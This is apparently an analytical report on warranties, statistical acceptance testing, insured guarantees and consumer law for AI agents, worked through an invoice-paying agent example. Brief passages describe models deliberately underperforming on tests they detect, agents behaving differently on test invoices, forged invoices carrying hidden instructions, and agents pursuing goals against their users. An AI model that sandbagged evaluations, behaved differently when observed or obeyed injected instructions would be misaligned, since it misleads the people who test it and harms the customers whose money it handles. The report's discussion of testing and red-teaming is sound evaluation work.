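So 300 clean tests support an upper bound of about 1% on the error rate. Kaur (2026) calculates the exact number of tests as 299 in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The true error rate could be far lower, but the tests do not rule out 1%, which would mean 10,000 errors in a million payments. The table uses the earlier average loss of $1,000 per wrong payment and assumes that a clerk needs two minutes to check each result.

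| Clean tests | Upper bound on error rate | Possible errors in a million payments | Possible losses | Clerk's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | $10 million | 10 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | $1 million | 100 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | $100,000 | 1,000 hours |

At $30 an hour, checking the longest test costs $30,000, which is little compared with the uncertainty it removes. But testing can't rule out very rare disasters in the same way, because showing that their rate is below one in ten million would take 30 million tests without a failure. Kaur compared eight sets of safety tests with this kind of calculation and found them large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

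Demanding a perfect record also rejects good products. An agent with a true error rate of 0.05% has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 tests without a mistake. A fairer test would use 20,000 invoices and allow up to 12 errors. An agent with a true error rate of 0.1% would then pass about 4% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.05% would pass about 79% of the time. Mayer Brown similarly suggests acceptance tests with statistical thresholds, since one successful run is weak evidence of reliability when software's output varies.

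A contract can set separate limits for different mistakes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) checks the amount, the account identifier and the currency separately, each with its own tolerable error rate. Establishing five separate bounds takes more evidence than establishing one, because any of the five could be wrong. To be 95% confident in all of them at once, the tester can require 99% confidence in each, which raises the number of clean invoices needed for a 0.1% bound from 2,995 to about 4,600.

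### Average accuracy is not enough

One agent can be much easier to warrant than another with the same accuracy. Suppose both process ten equally common kinds of invoice. The first always handles nine kinds correctly and always fails on the tenth, while the second gets every kind right 90% of the time. The first agent's developer can exclude the tenth kind from the warranty and promise nearly perfect results on the rest. The second agent's developer can't do the same, because its failures are spread evenly across all ten kinds.

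*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference by running each task several times. If an agent succeeds on a share s of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2s − 1)². The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.64. The study tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service, with five runs per task, and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Most models handled simulated technical faults well, but many were still sensitive to rewording, such as a customer writing "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". In customer service, the most common violation for every model was an incorrect charge or refund.

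Those results are useful for comparing models, but they could not support a warranty for the invoice agent. The customer-service test had only 26 tasks, because 24 of the original 50 contained errors such as wrong answers in the key. Running each task five times gives 130 runs. Even if all of them were independent and free of violations, the upper bound on the violation rate would be 2.3%. In addition, another AI model counted the violations, and that model makes mistakes.

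### Long tasks

If a task has 50 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time and a single failure ruins the result, the agent completes 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, of its tasks. At 99.9% per step, it completes about 95%. To complete 99.9% of its tasks, it would need a success rate of about 99.998% per step. A warranty should therefore cover the finished task, because an agent sold with a promise of "99% accuracy" for each step may fail about four tasks in ten.

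This calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that the agent never corrects a mistake. But one badly scanned invoice might cause failures at several steps of the same task. The failures would then be concentrated in fewer tasks, and the agent would complete more than 61% of its tasks.

Shared causes of error are more harmful when one agent checks another. Suppose the invoice agent makes an error in 1% of payments and a second agent misses 1% of errors. If their mistakes were independent, one payment in 10,000 would be wrong and go undetected. But if both use the same model and the checker misses half of the first agent's errors, one payment in 200 would be. Pan and colleagues report that agents built on the same model tend to fail together, and they warn against multiplying the agents' separate reliability figures.

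Developers can also test a long task in parts by starting the agent from prepared points along the way. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) notes that this can mislead when the prepared situations differ from those the agent reaches in real use, or when several attempts share a hidden cause.

### Why good test results may not last

In the 3/n rule, n is the number of independent tests, which may be smaller than the number of invoices. Suppose the tester uses 3,000 invoices from 30 suppliers, and whether the agent makes an error depends entirely on the supplier's layout. The tester then has only 30 independent tests, and the bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%.

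Fraudsters cause a different problem because they look for the agent's weaknesses. An agent might pay 30,000 ordinary invoices correctly and still pay the first forged one that contains the right hidden instruction. Nobody can give a fixed failure rate for attacks that change whenever one stops working. A red team, a group of skilled attackers hired by the developer, can provide better evidence than additional ordinary tests. In Kaur's illustration, a red team would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. One failed attempt by that team provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean results from an ordinary test for a harm that occurs once in 1,000 prompts. These figures are hypothetical, and a developer would need to establish how good its red team is.

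Conditions also change without any attacker. A presentation published by the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) separates changes in the inputs from changes in the correct answer. The invoice agent's inputs would change if the furniture maker took on suppliers who send handwritten invoices, and the correct answer would change if a new tax rule altered the amount due on an otherwise identical invoice. Some house-valuation systems lost more than $300 million because they failed to adjust when prices fell, according to the notes to an episode of the podcast Data Science Conversations.

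Pan and colleagues advise retesting the affected parts whenever the model, a prompt, a tool or a workflow changes, because the old evidence may no longer apply. The developer of the invoice agent may not control when these changes happen if it builds on another company's model. A warranty that covered only the version on sale at signing could become worthless within months, so the draft requires new tests after each material update and keeps the same threshold.

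Thompson Coburn's *Let's Talk About Warranties in AI Transactions for Health Care Organizations* (2026) recommends a promise that updates will not materially reduce existing functionality unless the law requires it. This promise is useful, but the parties could dispute what "materially" means. An update that raised the error rate from 0.02% to 0.08% would quadruple the customer's losses, and the developer might still call the change minor. Without an express promise, the customer would probably have trouble relying on sales law, which mainly concerns the condition of goods on delivery.

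### Promises that are easy or hard to keep

A developer can warrant permission limits more confidently than error rates if it doesn't rely on the model to obey them. Pan and colleagues recommend a separate control that checks each action and that the agent can't disable. For the invoice agent, this could be a short program that blocks any payment to an account outside the approved list. The developer is then warranting ordinary software, which it can test much more thoroughly than the model. A spending limit has to cover totals as well as single payments, or the agent could get around it by splitting a large payment.

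Record-keeping and response times are also suitable for a warranty, because a customer can easily check whether the developer kept the logs or answered an emergency call within an hour. These promises don't prevent a wrong payment by themselves, but they help the customer stop the next one and prove its claim.

Good conduct in situations nobody foresaw is much harder to warrant, because a tester can't draw a representative sample of those situations. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that conflict with what its user wants. The developer could still promise to pay for any loss from an action that no reasonable employee would have thought authorised. A court could apply that standard, but the developer would be guessing at the cost, so it would probably insist on a low cap on its liability.

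One part of this conduct, whether a model admits that it doesn't know something, is easier to measure. A tester can ask factual questions with known answers and count how often the model guesses when it can't answer correctly. If one model guesses in 60% of those cases and another in 10%, the difference could matter to a customer who wants an agent to ask about an unclear invoice instead of inventing an account number.

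But a model with a lower guessing rate can still give more wrong answers. If the first model answers 95% of all questions correctly and the second only half, the first gives wrong answers to 3% of questions and the second to 5%. A model may also guess more or less often in use than in a quiz, so the developer would have to measure how often its agent guesses on real invoices.

### Improving the number instead of the agent

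A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would have a guessing rate of zero. The invoice agent could similarly avoid nearly all wrong payments by sending every invoice to a clerk, which is why the draft also limits referrals. Each additional metric makes gaming harder but also lengthens the contract and gives the parties more to argue about.

A customer-service agent's measured success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. Intercom, which sells an agent called Fin, counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer was satisfactory or leaves without asking for more help, which it calls an "assumed resolution". Some customers who leave got what they needed, but others presumably gave up. A developer paid per resolution could increase its count by making human help harder to find. A follow-up survey, or a count of customers who return with the same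 problem within a week, would make the measure more reliable.

The agent may also behave differently during a test. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform on tests they detect. For the invoice agent, the greater worry is that it takes more care when an invoice looks artificial. If it detects that all 3,000 invoices are tests, the results measure only how it behaves on invoices it detects as tests, and adding more of the same kind won't show how it handles real ones.

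A warranty has an advantage over a certificate here, because an agent that performs well only in tests will cost its developer money. Under the draft warranty, the developer pays for wrong payments that appear in the customer's bank records. The developer still needs a realistic estimate of the agent's performance before it sets a price. It could get one by running the agent on a customer's live invoices for a few months while clerks make the actual payments.

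### Service levels and pay for results

Large customers have begun to negotiate such promises. Morgan Lewis' *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* reports that more deals now include performance benchmarks, accuracy thresholds and duties to fix poor results, although vendors resist some of these terms. Mayer Brown divides the possible commitments into four groups: the system's delivery, its continued operation, the agent's performance and the customer's business results. Companies that install agents often resist broad guarantees of performance or business results, because both also depend on the customer's data and on models that other companies can change.

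Some developers publish guarantees that any qualifying customer can use. Fin has two, and Fini (2025), a rival customer-service agent, has one.

| Guarantee | What triggers it | Minimum use | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin, satisfaction | A new customer is not satisfied within 90 days | 250 paid conversations | Refund of Fin fees, up to $1 million |
| Fin, success programme | Fin resolves fewer than 65% of conversations | More than 250,000 conversations a month | $1 million |
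| Fini | Fini resolves fewer than 90% of eligible queries, satisfies customers no better than human staff do, or takes more than 30 seconds on average to respond | 100,000 conversations in 90 days and a million tickets a year | Fees for the first 90 days |

Fin's success programme is the most serious of the three. At the list price of $0.99 per result, a customer with 250,000 conversations a month and a 65% resolution rate would pay about $161,000 a month, so $1 million is roughly six months' fees. The risk to Intercom looks moderate, because it reports an average resolution rate of 76%. Despite its "$1M" headline, the satisfaction guarantee refunds only what customers spent on Fin, and Intercom can cancel the offer at any time (Intercom, *Fin Guarantee*, 2025).

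A customer could measure a 90% resolution rate to within about two percentage points with 1,000 randomly chosen conversations, far fewer than the minimum of 100,000 that Fini says is necessary for valid statistics. Fini also excludes fraud reviews and legal escalations, and its terms don't make clear whether a customer has to show one of the three failures or all of them.

Many agent companies charge only for results, which works like a small automatic warranty. Intercom charges nothing when a customer asks for a human or a procedure fails. Sierra, which also sells customer-service agents, agrees in advance what counts as a result and usually charges nothing if a case goes to a person. Sierra says this pricing focuses its whole staff on results but is more complex to put into a contract than a fee per user.

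Paying developers for results gives them a good reason to reduce visible failures but does little about costly hidden ones. If the invoice developer charged $1 per payment and refunded the fee for each failure, it would bear a thousandth of the average $1,000 loss, which is far too little to affect its spending in the earlier model of liability. If nobody noticed that a payment had gone to the wrong account, the developer would keep its fee.

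### Insured guarantees

A small developer may be unable to pay claims under its warranty, so some insurers cover them. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes how the reinsurer has done this since 2018, when it insured a fraud-detection model. Munich Re first examines how the developer builds and updates the model, then uses past performance to estimate future errors. A developer can even guarantee that its model will catch every fraudulent transaction, with Munich Re paying the losses from those it misses.

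The triggers for payment vary. Munich Re's *aiSure* page lists Barkr, which values luxury goods used as security for loans and pays the difference if its valuation is wrong. In a case study about mortgage lending, Munich Re covers mistakes that a human valuer would not have made. That trigger resembles the trade standard in the warranty of merchantability. It would be harder to apply than an error count because someone has to decide what a human would have done.

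Armilla AI, a specialist insurance agency, offers something similar. Its *AI Insurance* says the warranty pays if a product misses the contract's targets for accuracy, bias or business results. *Protecting AI Solution Developers with Guaranteed Performance*, also from Armilla, presents insurance as the way to fund a contractual promise, which can be worthless if the developer has no money. Armilla's liability cover for hallucinations and declining performance grew out of its earlier warranty product, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

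| Product | Trigger | Highest published limit | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's cover, sold with Mosaic | The model misses an accuracy target agreed with the customer | €15 million | Review of the model and its past performance |
| Armilla's warranty | The product misses a target in the contract | Not stated | Assessment by Armilla |
| Armilla's liability cover | Claims over the system's underperformance | $25 million | Independent certification for each policy |
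| ElevenLabs' policy for its voice agents | Not stated | Not stated | 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories |

The Royal Gazette reported the Mosaic figures, and Armilla AI announced the $25 million limit. ElevenLabs obtained its policy through the AIUC-1 certificate from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). The 5,835 tests come to about 417 per category if divided evenly. If the agents had passed every test, and the tests were independent, the results would support an upper bound of about 0.7% on the failure rate in each category. ElevenLabs has not said how many tests its agents failed.

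In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser sees a conflict of interest because AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. The company being certified also chooses which agent to submit. AIUC's founders answer that they lose money if a certified agent causes claims. That is a fair reply if AIUC itself bears a substantial part of the losses. Customers should still check that the certificate covers the version and tools they are buying.

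The price of an insured warranty depends heavily on testing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formula that multiplies the size of a typical loss by its probability and the amount of use, adjusts for the system and the industry, and adds a profit margin. Suppose a customer has 12,000 payments a year and an average loss of $1,000 per failure, and the insurer takes a 20% margin and makes no adjustments. After 300 tests without a failure, a cautious insurer that priced at the upper bound of 1% for the probability of a loss would charge $150,000 a year, five times what the agent cost. It would charge $15,000 after 3,000 such tests and $1,500 after 30,000.

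Measurement also determines whether insurance helps or harms reliability. If every developer pays the same premium, an insured developer has little reason to prevent errors, because the insurer pays for them. If the premium follows the measured error rate, the developer saves money by improving its agent. Trout and colleagues want insurers to base premiums on frequently repeated tests, and they report that nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports. Their lead author works for AIUC, which would benefit from more testing, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes basing prices on records of what agents do in use, which should be harder to game than a test.

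There is little evidence yet of how well any of this works. Munich Re and Armilla advertise their customers but not how many claims they have paid, and Trout and colleagues say data on the cost of AI incidents is scarce. Most of Munich Re's named examples are models that make one kind of prediction, such as whether a borrower will repay, and these are easier to insure than an agent that takes 50 steps across several programs.

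Insurers most fear a single error that hits thousands of customers at once. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business use, so they advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by failures of the underlying model. To apply that exclusion, an insurer might rerun the agent's instructions on the model alone to see whether the model or the developer's software caused the mistake. If the invoice developer had bought such a policy and the model had misread the account number, the insurer would not pay, and the developer would still owe the furniture maker its $80,000.

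## Where does the law already forbid or limit disclaimers?

Intercom and Munich Re chose to offer their guarantees. A developer that doesn't want to offer one can usually sell its agent "as is". Consumer law sometimes prevents this, but how much it protects customers depends on where they live and whether they are consumers or businesses.

### US consumer law

Under the Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act, a federal statute from 1975, a company that gives a consumer a written warranty can't disclaim the implied warranties on the same product. The Act doesn't require anyone to give a warranty. If the company labels its written warranty "limited", it can make the implied ones expire at the same time, if the period is reasonable. It can usually still exclude consequential loss. Consumers who win can recover their legal fees, which makes small claims more practical.

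Two definitions keep most AI services outside the act. A consumer product must be tangible and of a kind people normally use for personal, family or household purposes. A written warranty must promise that the product is free of defects, that it will perform at a stated level for a stated period, or that the company will repair, replace or refund it. A chatbot subscription isn't tangible, and its terms contain almost no promises about quality.

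A smart speaker with a one-year warranty meets both definitions. But if its AI assistant runs on the maker's servers, the maker could argue that the assistant is a separate service.

For physical products, the act also discourages the narrow promises that Gomulkiewicz wanted software companies to make. A company can disclaim everything if it promises nothing in writing, but even a modest written promise prevents it from disclaiming merchantability.

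California's Song-Beverly Consumer Warranty Act of 1970 restricts disclaimers further. Every retail sale of new consumer goods in the state carries an implied warranty of merchantability from both the manufacturer and the retailer. A seller can avoid it only with a conspicuous notice, normally attached to the goods, that the buyer takes the entire risk and will pay for any repairs. A company that gives an express warranty can't avoid the implied one even with this notice. *Isip*, the case about the lurching Mercedes, was brought under this act.

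Song-Beverly covers goods that people buy or lease. That clearly includes a car with driver-assistance software, but an online account fits the description poorly, even though the statute doesn't use the word "tangible". A few states have broader rules. Massachusetts, for example, generally does not enforce disclaimers of the implied warranties in consumer sales.

### A paid AI subscription in the EU

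The EU's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), known as the Digital Content Directive, covers both digital content, such as a downloaded program, and digital services that let a consumer create, process, store or access data. Its protection therefore doesn't depend on whether software counts as goods. Member states must put its rules into their own law, and those rules have applied since January 1, 2022. States may not give consumers more or less protection than the directive provides, except where it allows them to.

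If a consumer in Lyon pays €20 a month for an AI assistant that answers questions and drafts letters, the assistant is almost certainly a digital service. A free account can also be covered if the company uses the consumer's personal data for more than supplying the service or meeting legal duties. Pandit and colleagues found that five of the six AI services they studied said they trained models on what users typed unless they opted out, so many free users are probably covered.

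Under Article 7, the assistant must first have the quality and functions that the contract requires. It must also suit any particular purpose that the consumer mentioned before signing up and the seller accepted. These requirements give the subscriber in Lyon very little protection, because AI companies' terms describe few functions and a sign-up page rarely has anywhere to state a purpose.

Article 8 is more useful because it sets an objective standard. The assistant must be fit for the normal uses of such services, and it must have the qualities and performance that are normal for them and that a consumer may reasonably expect. Public statements, including advertising, help determine what is reasonable unless the seller shows that it couldn't reasonably have known about them, that they had been corrected before the sale, or that they couldn't have influenced the purchase.

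This reverses the American position on advertisements. In the Hawaii crane case, advertisements the buyer had never seen were not part of the bargain, whereas in the EU the seller has to show that its advertisement could not have influenced the buyer's decision. Statements by companies further up the supply chain also count, so a small firm that sells a study app built on another company's model may have to meet expectations created by the model developer's advertising. The paid service must also match any trial version, which could help a customer whose paid plan works worse than the free plan they upgraded from.

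Normal performance is harder to determine for an AI assistant. All of them sometimes make things up, so one invented quotation probably doesn't breach Article 8, but a service that invents far more than its competitors probably does. As with Wyse's terminals in *Step-Saver*, a fault that every product shares is difficult to challenge, although a court could still decide that consumers reasonably expect better.

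A Munich court faced a similar question about Tesla's Autopilot under German sales law. *Der Spiegel* reported in 2022 that the court had ordered Tesla to repay most of the €112,000 a customer had paid for a Model X. An expert found that the car did not reliably recognise obstacles and sometimes braked for no reason. Tesla argued that Autopilot wasn't designed for city traffic, but the court thought drivers couldn't be expected to keep switching it on and off. The decision doesn't settle how a court would treat a chatbot, but it suggests that a company can't always defend an unreliable system by blaming customers for using it in the wrong place.

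### Updates, proof and remedies

The company must supply the updates, including security updates, that keep the assistant up to standard for as long as the subscription lasts. Article 19 allows other changes only if the contract permits them and gives a valid reason, and the company must tell the customer about them clearly and charge nothing extra. If a change makes the service more than slightly worse, the company must give reasonable advance notice, and the customer can cancel free of charge within 30 days. This right to cancel doesn't apply if the company lets customers keep the old version and that version still meets the standard.

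All six services that Pandit and colleagues studied reserved the right to change without notice. A company that replaced its model with a much weaker one overnight would have trouble relying on that term against a paying customer in the EU. The dismissal of the good-faith claim in *Kahn* suggests that American subscribers have less protection.

The burden of proof also favours the consumer. For a one-off purchase, if a fault appears within a year, the seller must prove that the product met the standard when it was supplied. For a subscription, the seller has this burden throughout the contract. The consumer must still identify a fault and help, within reason, to find out whether their own equipment caused it. This suits AI services well, because the company has the logs and test results, while the customer may have only a few screenshots.

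The remedies are modest. The company must first fix the service free of charge and within a reasonable time. If it fails, or if the fault is serious enough, the consumer can get a price reduction or, unless the fault is minor, cancel. If the assistant cost €20 a month and was worth half its price for three months, the reduction would be €30.

The directive leaves damages to national law. If the assistant also lost the subscriber €1,000 by booking the wrong flights, French law would decide whether the company owed that money. The directive therefore doesn't cover consequential loss, which is most of the harm an agent can do. It also excludes financial services, and a developer whose agent pays household bills might argue that this is a financial service.

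### How a company can depart from the standard

Article 22 makes a term non-binding if it takes away the consumer's rights under the directive before the consumer has reported the problem. An "as is" clause in the terms of use therefore has no effect on these rights. After a complaint, the two sides may settle on any terms they like.

Article 8 leaves one narrow exception. A company can supply a service that falls below the objective standard if it tells the consumer specifically which characteristic falls short and the consumer expressly and separately accepts this. A warning that "AI can make mistakes" is too general, but it might be enough to have the consumer tick a separate box beside the statement "This assistant gives a wrong source in about one of every ten citations."

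The exception pushes companies to disclose specific faults, which American disclaimers don't do. Consumers may tick the extra box without reading it, as they do with licences. But a company can't write the disclosure without measuring how often its assistant gets citations wrong, and journalists and competitors will read it even if customers don't.

Pandit and colleagues found that every service except Gemini used an explicit "as is" clause. Most qualified their disclaimers by referring to applicable law, but DeepSeek did not, and its terms said that only Chinese law applied. Pandit and colleagues argue that such terms are potentially unfair under a separate 1993 EU directive, whose list of suspect terms includes limits on consumers' rights when a company performs badly. The list is only indicative, and a court would have to judge each clause. An unenforceable disclaimer can still help a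 company if it discourages customers from complaining.

### The United Kingdom and Australia

The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires digital content to be of satisfactory quality, fit for any particular purpose the consumer made known, and as described. The seller can't exclude these requirements. The consumer can ask for repair or replacement and then for a price reduction of up to the full price. If the content damages the consumer's device or other data, the seller must repair the damage or pay for it, but only if reasonable care would have prevented it.

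The act has separate rules for services, which a business must provide with reasonable care and skill. If a court treated an AI subscription as a service rather than digital content, a customer who got a bad answer might have to show that the business was careless, and would lose the main advantage of a warranty. So the UK still has a version of the American argument about goods and services, which the EU avoided by covering both in one directive.

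Australia has settled much of that argument. In *The Applicability of Product Liability to Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Nguyen (2026) explains that the Australian Consumer Law has defined software as goods since its adoption in 2010, and that courts have applied this definition to software in any form. Nguyen argues that AI systems are a kind of software, built from data instead of fixed instructions. Other scholars disagree, including Prifti, who considers AI a service because its results vary, as a skilled professional's do.

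Australian law gives buyers consumer guarantees that goods will be of acceptable quality, match their description and suit any purpose the buyer made known. Any term that excludes the guarantees is void. A buyer can also claim compensation for reasonably foreseeable loss, so the guarantees cover more of the damage an AI agent is likely to cause than the EU directive does.

In *ACCC v Valve* (2016), the Federal Court applied these guarantees to Valve, an American company that runs the online game shop Steam. Valve excluded warranties in its terms and told customers that they could not get refunds. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued Valve in 2014 for misleading customers about their rights. Valve replied that it supplied services, that it did not do business in Australia, and that the law of Washington State governed its contracts. The court rejected all three arguments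 and later fined the company A$3 million. Valve lost its appeal in 2017.

Washington law, which had protected Timberline from Mortenson's $1.95 million claim, did not protect Valve from Australian consumer law. An AI company that relies on an American choice-of-law clause is in a similar position to Valve. The Valve case is a less certain guide to online AI services, because Steam's customers downloaded their games. If a customer receives no copy of the model, a court might instead apply the guarantees for services, which require due care and skill and fitness for a purpose the customer made known.

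### The new EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products that reach the EU market or enter service after December 8, 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and ends the dispute over whether software is a product. Software now counts as one whether it is installed on a computer, built into a device or running in the cloud (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). The recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, treat the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer (DataGuidance, *EU*, 2024).

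Under Article 15, no contract can limit or exclude the manufacturer's liability to an injured person. But only individuals can claim compensation, and only for certain kinds of harm.

| What the agent does | Does the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| Turns off the heating in January, so a pipe bursts and ruins the floor | Yes, as damage to private property |
| Deletes the family's photographs | Yes, as destruction of private data |
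| Recommends a dangerous dose of medicine, and someone falls ill | Yes, as personal injury |
| Sends €900 to the wrong plumber | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Deletes the customer records of a parent's business | No, because the data are professional |
| Stops working | No, because the directive excludes damage to the product itself |

The first three rows assume that a defect caused the harm. Covered claims also include financial losses resulting from the physical damage, such as a hotel bill while the floor dries. Januschewsky adds that claimants no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage, which makes smaller claims possible. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) also distinguishes harm to people from lost money, and notes that JPMorgan leaves the losses from an AI agent with the customer.

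Unlike a warranty, this liability concerns safety rather than quality. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. An assistant that gives useless but harmless answers is not defective, whatever its maker promised. But the claimant doesn't need a contract or a promise, so a neighbour whose ceiling the burst pipe damaged could also claim.

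The directive also has a defence that warranty law lacks. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. AI developers may rely on this defence for rare failures, but it should not protect a developer that ran 300 tests when 30,000 would have revealed the problem, because the defect was discoverable.

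Several rules make a claim against an AI company easier to prove. Once a claimant shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions. While the software is under its control, the company remains responsible for faulty updates and for failing to supply necessary safety updates.

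An injured person may be able to sue the developer of the underlying model as well as the company whose name is on the agent, if the model was a defective component. But Article 15 only protects injured people. Businesses can still divide liability among themselves by contract, so a model developer with an indemnity like OpenAI's could try to recover its share from the company that built the agent. The ban on disclaimers therefore does more to ensure that the victim is paid than to ensure that the company best able to fix the model bears the cost.

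It isn't always clear when an AI service becomes subject to the new rules. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update after the starting date may bring an older product under them. Companies often replace the models behind their assistants, so an assistant launched in 2023 may not stay under the old rules for long.

Most member states have been slow to adopt the directive. In September, Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) counted three states that had finished, twelve that had draft laws, seven that had taken early steps and five that had made no known public progress.

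| Stage in September 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Finished | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| Early steps | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany's parliament passed its law on October 8, according to Januschewsky. Austria's justice ministry submitted a draft for consultation on October 23, but the government had not introduced a bill by December 4. CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland must also adopt the rules. A directive generally can't impose duties on a private company until a state has put it into national law, so until Spain does, someone injured by an AI product there would probably have to rely on Spain's existing rules.

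The national laws will also differ. Finland is keeping its existing rule that manufacturers can't use the defence about undiscoverable defects. Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the rule on difficulties of proof, which might let more claimants use it. As Lanphear and colleagues point out, the directive doesn't clearly allow that change, and courts may have to decide whether it is valid.

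### The gap for business buyers

The furniture maker gets very little from these laws, even though it lost far more than most consumers would.

| Law | Does it cover the furniture maker's $80,000? |
|---|---|
| Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act | No, because the agent isn't a tangible household product |
| Song-Beverly Act | No, because the agent is for business use |
| EU Digital Content Directive | No, because only individuals acting outside their trade are consumers |
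| UK Consumer Rights Act | No, for a similar reason |
| Australian consumer guarantees | Possibly, but the seller may be able to limit the remedy |
| EU Product Liability Directive | No, because the claimant is a company and the loss is purely financial |

Australia is the exception because its definition of a consumer includes a business that pays up to A$100,000 for goods or services, unless it buys them for resale or to use up in production. The $30,000 invoice agent should fall below this threshold. But if households don't ordinarily buy that kind of product, the seller can limit its liability to repairing or replacing it, or to paying for either. The furniture maker would then recover the $80,000 only if it showed that it was unfair or unreasonable for the seller to rely on that limit.

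English courts can apply a similar test to contracts between businesses under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977. In *St Albans City and District Council v ICL*, an error in ICL's software made the council overestimate its population and set a local tax too low. The council lost about £1.3 million, but the contract limited ICL's liability to £100,000. The trial judge held that the limit was unreasonable, partly because ICL was a large company with £50 million of insurance. In 1996 the Court of Appeal reduced the damages but agreed that the limit was unreasonable.

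The facts resemble *Mortenson*, but the customer won. English businesses can't count on that result. In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal upheld a cap at roughly the price of the software, about £105,000, against a claim for £5.5 million. The court reasoned that two experienced companies of similar bargaining power were the best judges of their own contract. A small deployer that accepted an AI company's standard terms online resembles the council more than Watford, since it had no chance to negotiate.

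There is a fair argument for treating businesses differently from consumers. Businesses can compare suppliers, buy insurance and pay for legal advice, and a mandatory warranty would stop a construction firm from accepting a low cap on the developer's liability in return for a low price. But a furniture maker with 20 employees can't judge an agent's failure rate any better than a consumer can, and its size doesn't help it much if the developer refuses to negotiate.

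Self-employed people can be bound by consumer terms that they can't challenge under the Digital Content Directive. For example, a bookkeeper who uses Claude Cowork on an individual plan has to accept the consumer terms, but isn't a consumer under the directive because they use the tool for work.

### Do mandatory rules change what companies do?

The EU rules on digital services had applied for almost four years when Pandit and colleagues collected the six companies' terms in November 2025. The companies still included warranty disclaimers in their terms and still offered their services in the EU. Neither fact shows whether the services became more reliable or more expensive.

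In June 2015, while the Australian case was pending, Valve began to offer refunds worldwide for games owned for less than two weeks and played for less than two hours. The lawsuit may have contributed, but competition could also explain the change, since its competitor Electronic Arts had introduced refunds for its own games in 2013. Easy refunds should give game makers some reason to fix faults that appear in the first two hours, but less reason to fix later ones.

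In the earlier model, a mandatory rule improves reliability only if it raises the share of losses that the developer pays. The Digital Content Directive may raise that share very little, because consumers have to claim what they are owed. If a faulty update entitled each of a million subscribers to €30, the company would owe €30 million, but it would pay only €300,000 if one in a hundred claimed. Article 21 requires states to let a public body, a consumer organisation or a similar group enforce the rules, and such a body could make the company fix the fault for everyone.

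The effect would be hard to measure by comparing countries or types of customer, because AI companies often run the same model for consumers and businesses in Europe and America. If a company fixed a fault because of European consumer law, the furniture maker would get the fix too.

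## Which reforms are proposed, and what would each change?

Under current US law, the furniture maker probably loses most of its $80,000 because of a contract it had little chance to negotiate. Some reformers would stop courts from enforcing such contracts. Others would give victims a tort claim that no contract can remove. How much a reform achieves depends on who is harmed and how, so we also need examples of injury and catastrophe.

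Suppose the furniture maker buys a second agent to start and stop its machines. The agent restarts a saw while a visiting electrician is repairing it. The injured electrician has $200,000 in medical bills and lost earnings, but no contract with the developer. For the catastrophe, suppose a developer with $500 million in assets sells an agent that breaks into an electricity company's control system and causes a blackout costing $10 billion.

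### Refusing to enforce standard terms

Fortnow and Kim would treat the terms of service for AI products as company policies rather than contracts, because customers can only accept or reject them. Courts would enforce only the parts that grant a licence and say how customers may use the product. Amazon, for example, could still limit its voice assistant Alexa to personal use, but it could not bind customers to the further terms mentioned in the sentence after that limit.

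Fortnow and Kim would also apply product liability law to all AI systems, tangible or not, and make companies strictly liable when their systems malfunction. They intend the ban on standard terms to last until regulations for the AI industry exist. If a court also applied Article 2 by analogy and found a breach, the furniture maker could recover its full $96,000. The ban would not help if the furniture maker had negotiated its contract, because it covers only standard terms.

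Ordinary software companies disclaim just as much, so Fortnow and Kim have to explain why AI is different. They compare ChatGPT with Google Sheets. Google also disclaims the accuracy of its spreadsheet program, but the program rarely miscalculates and contains only what its users put in. ChatGPT creates its own content, so it can cause harm that no user intended. The distinction is fair for these two products but hard to apply to a spreadsheet with a built-in AI assistant.

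The proposal could also remove terms that customers want. OpenAI's standard terms include a documentation warranty and a copyright indemnity, neither of which is a rule about licences or use. To avoid this, courts would probably have to enforce the promises in companies' terms while ignoring the disclaimers beside them.

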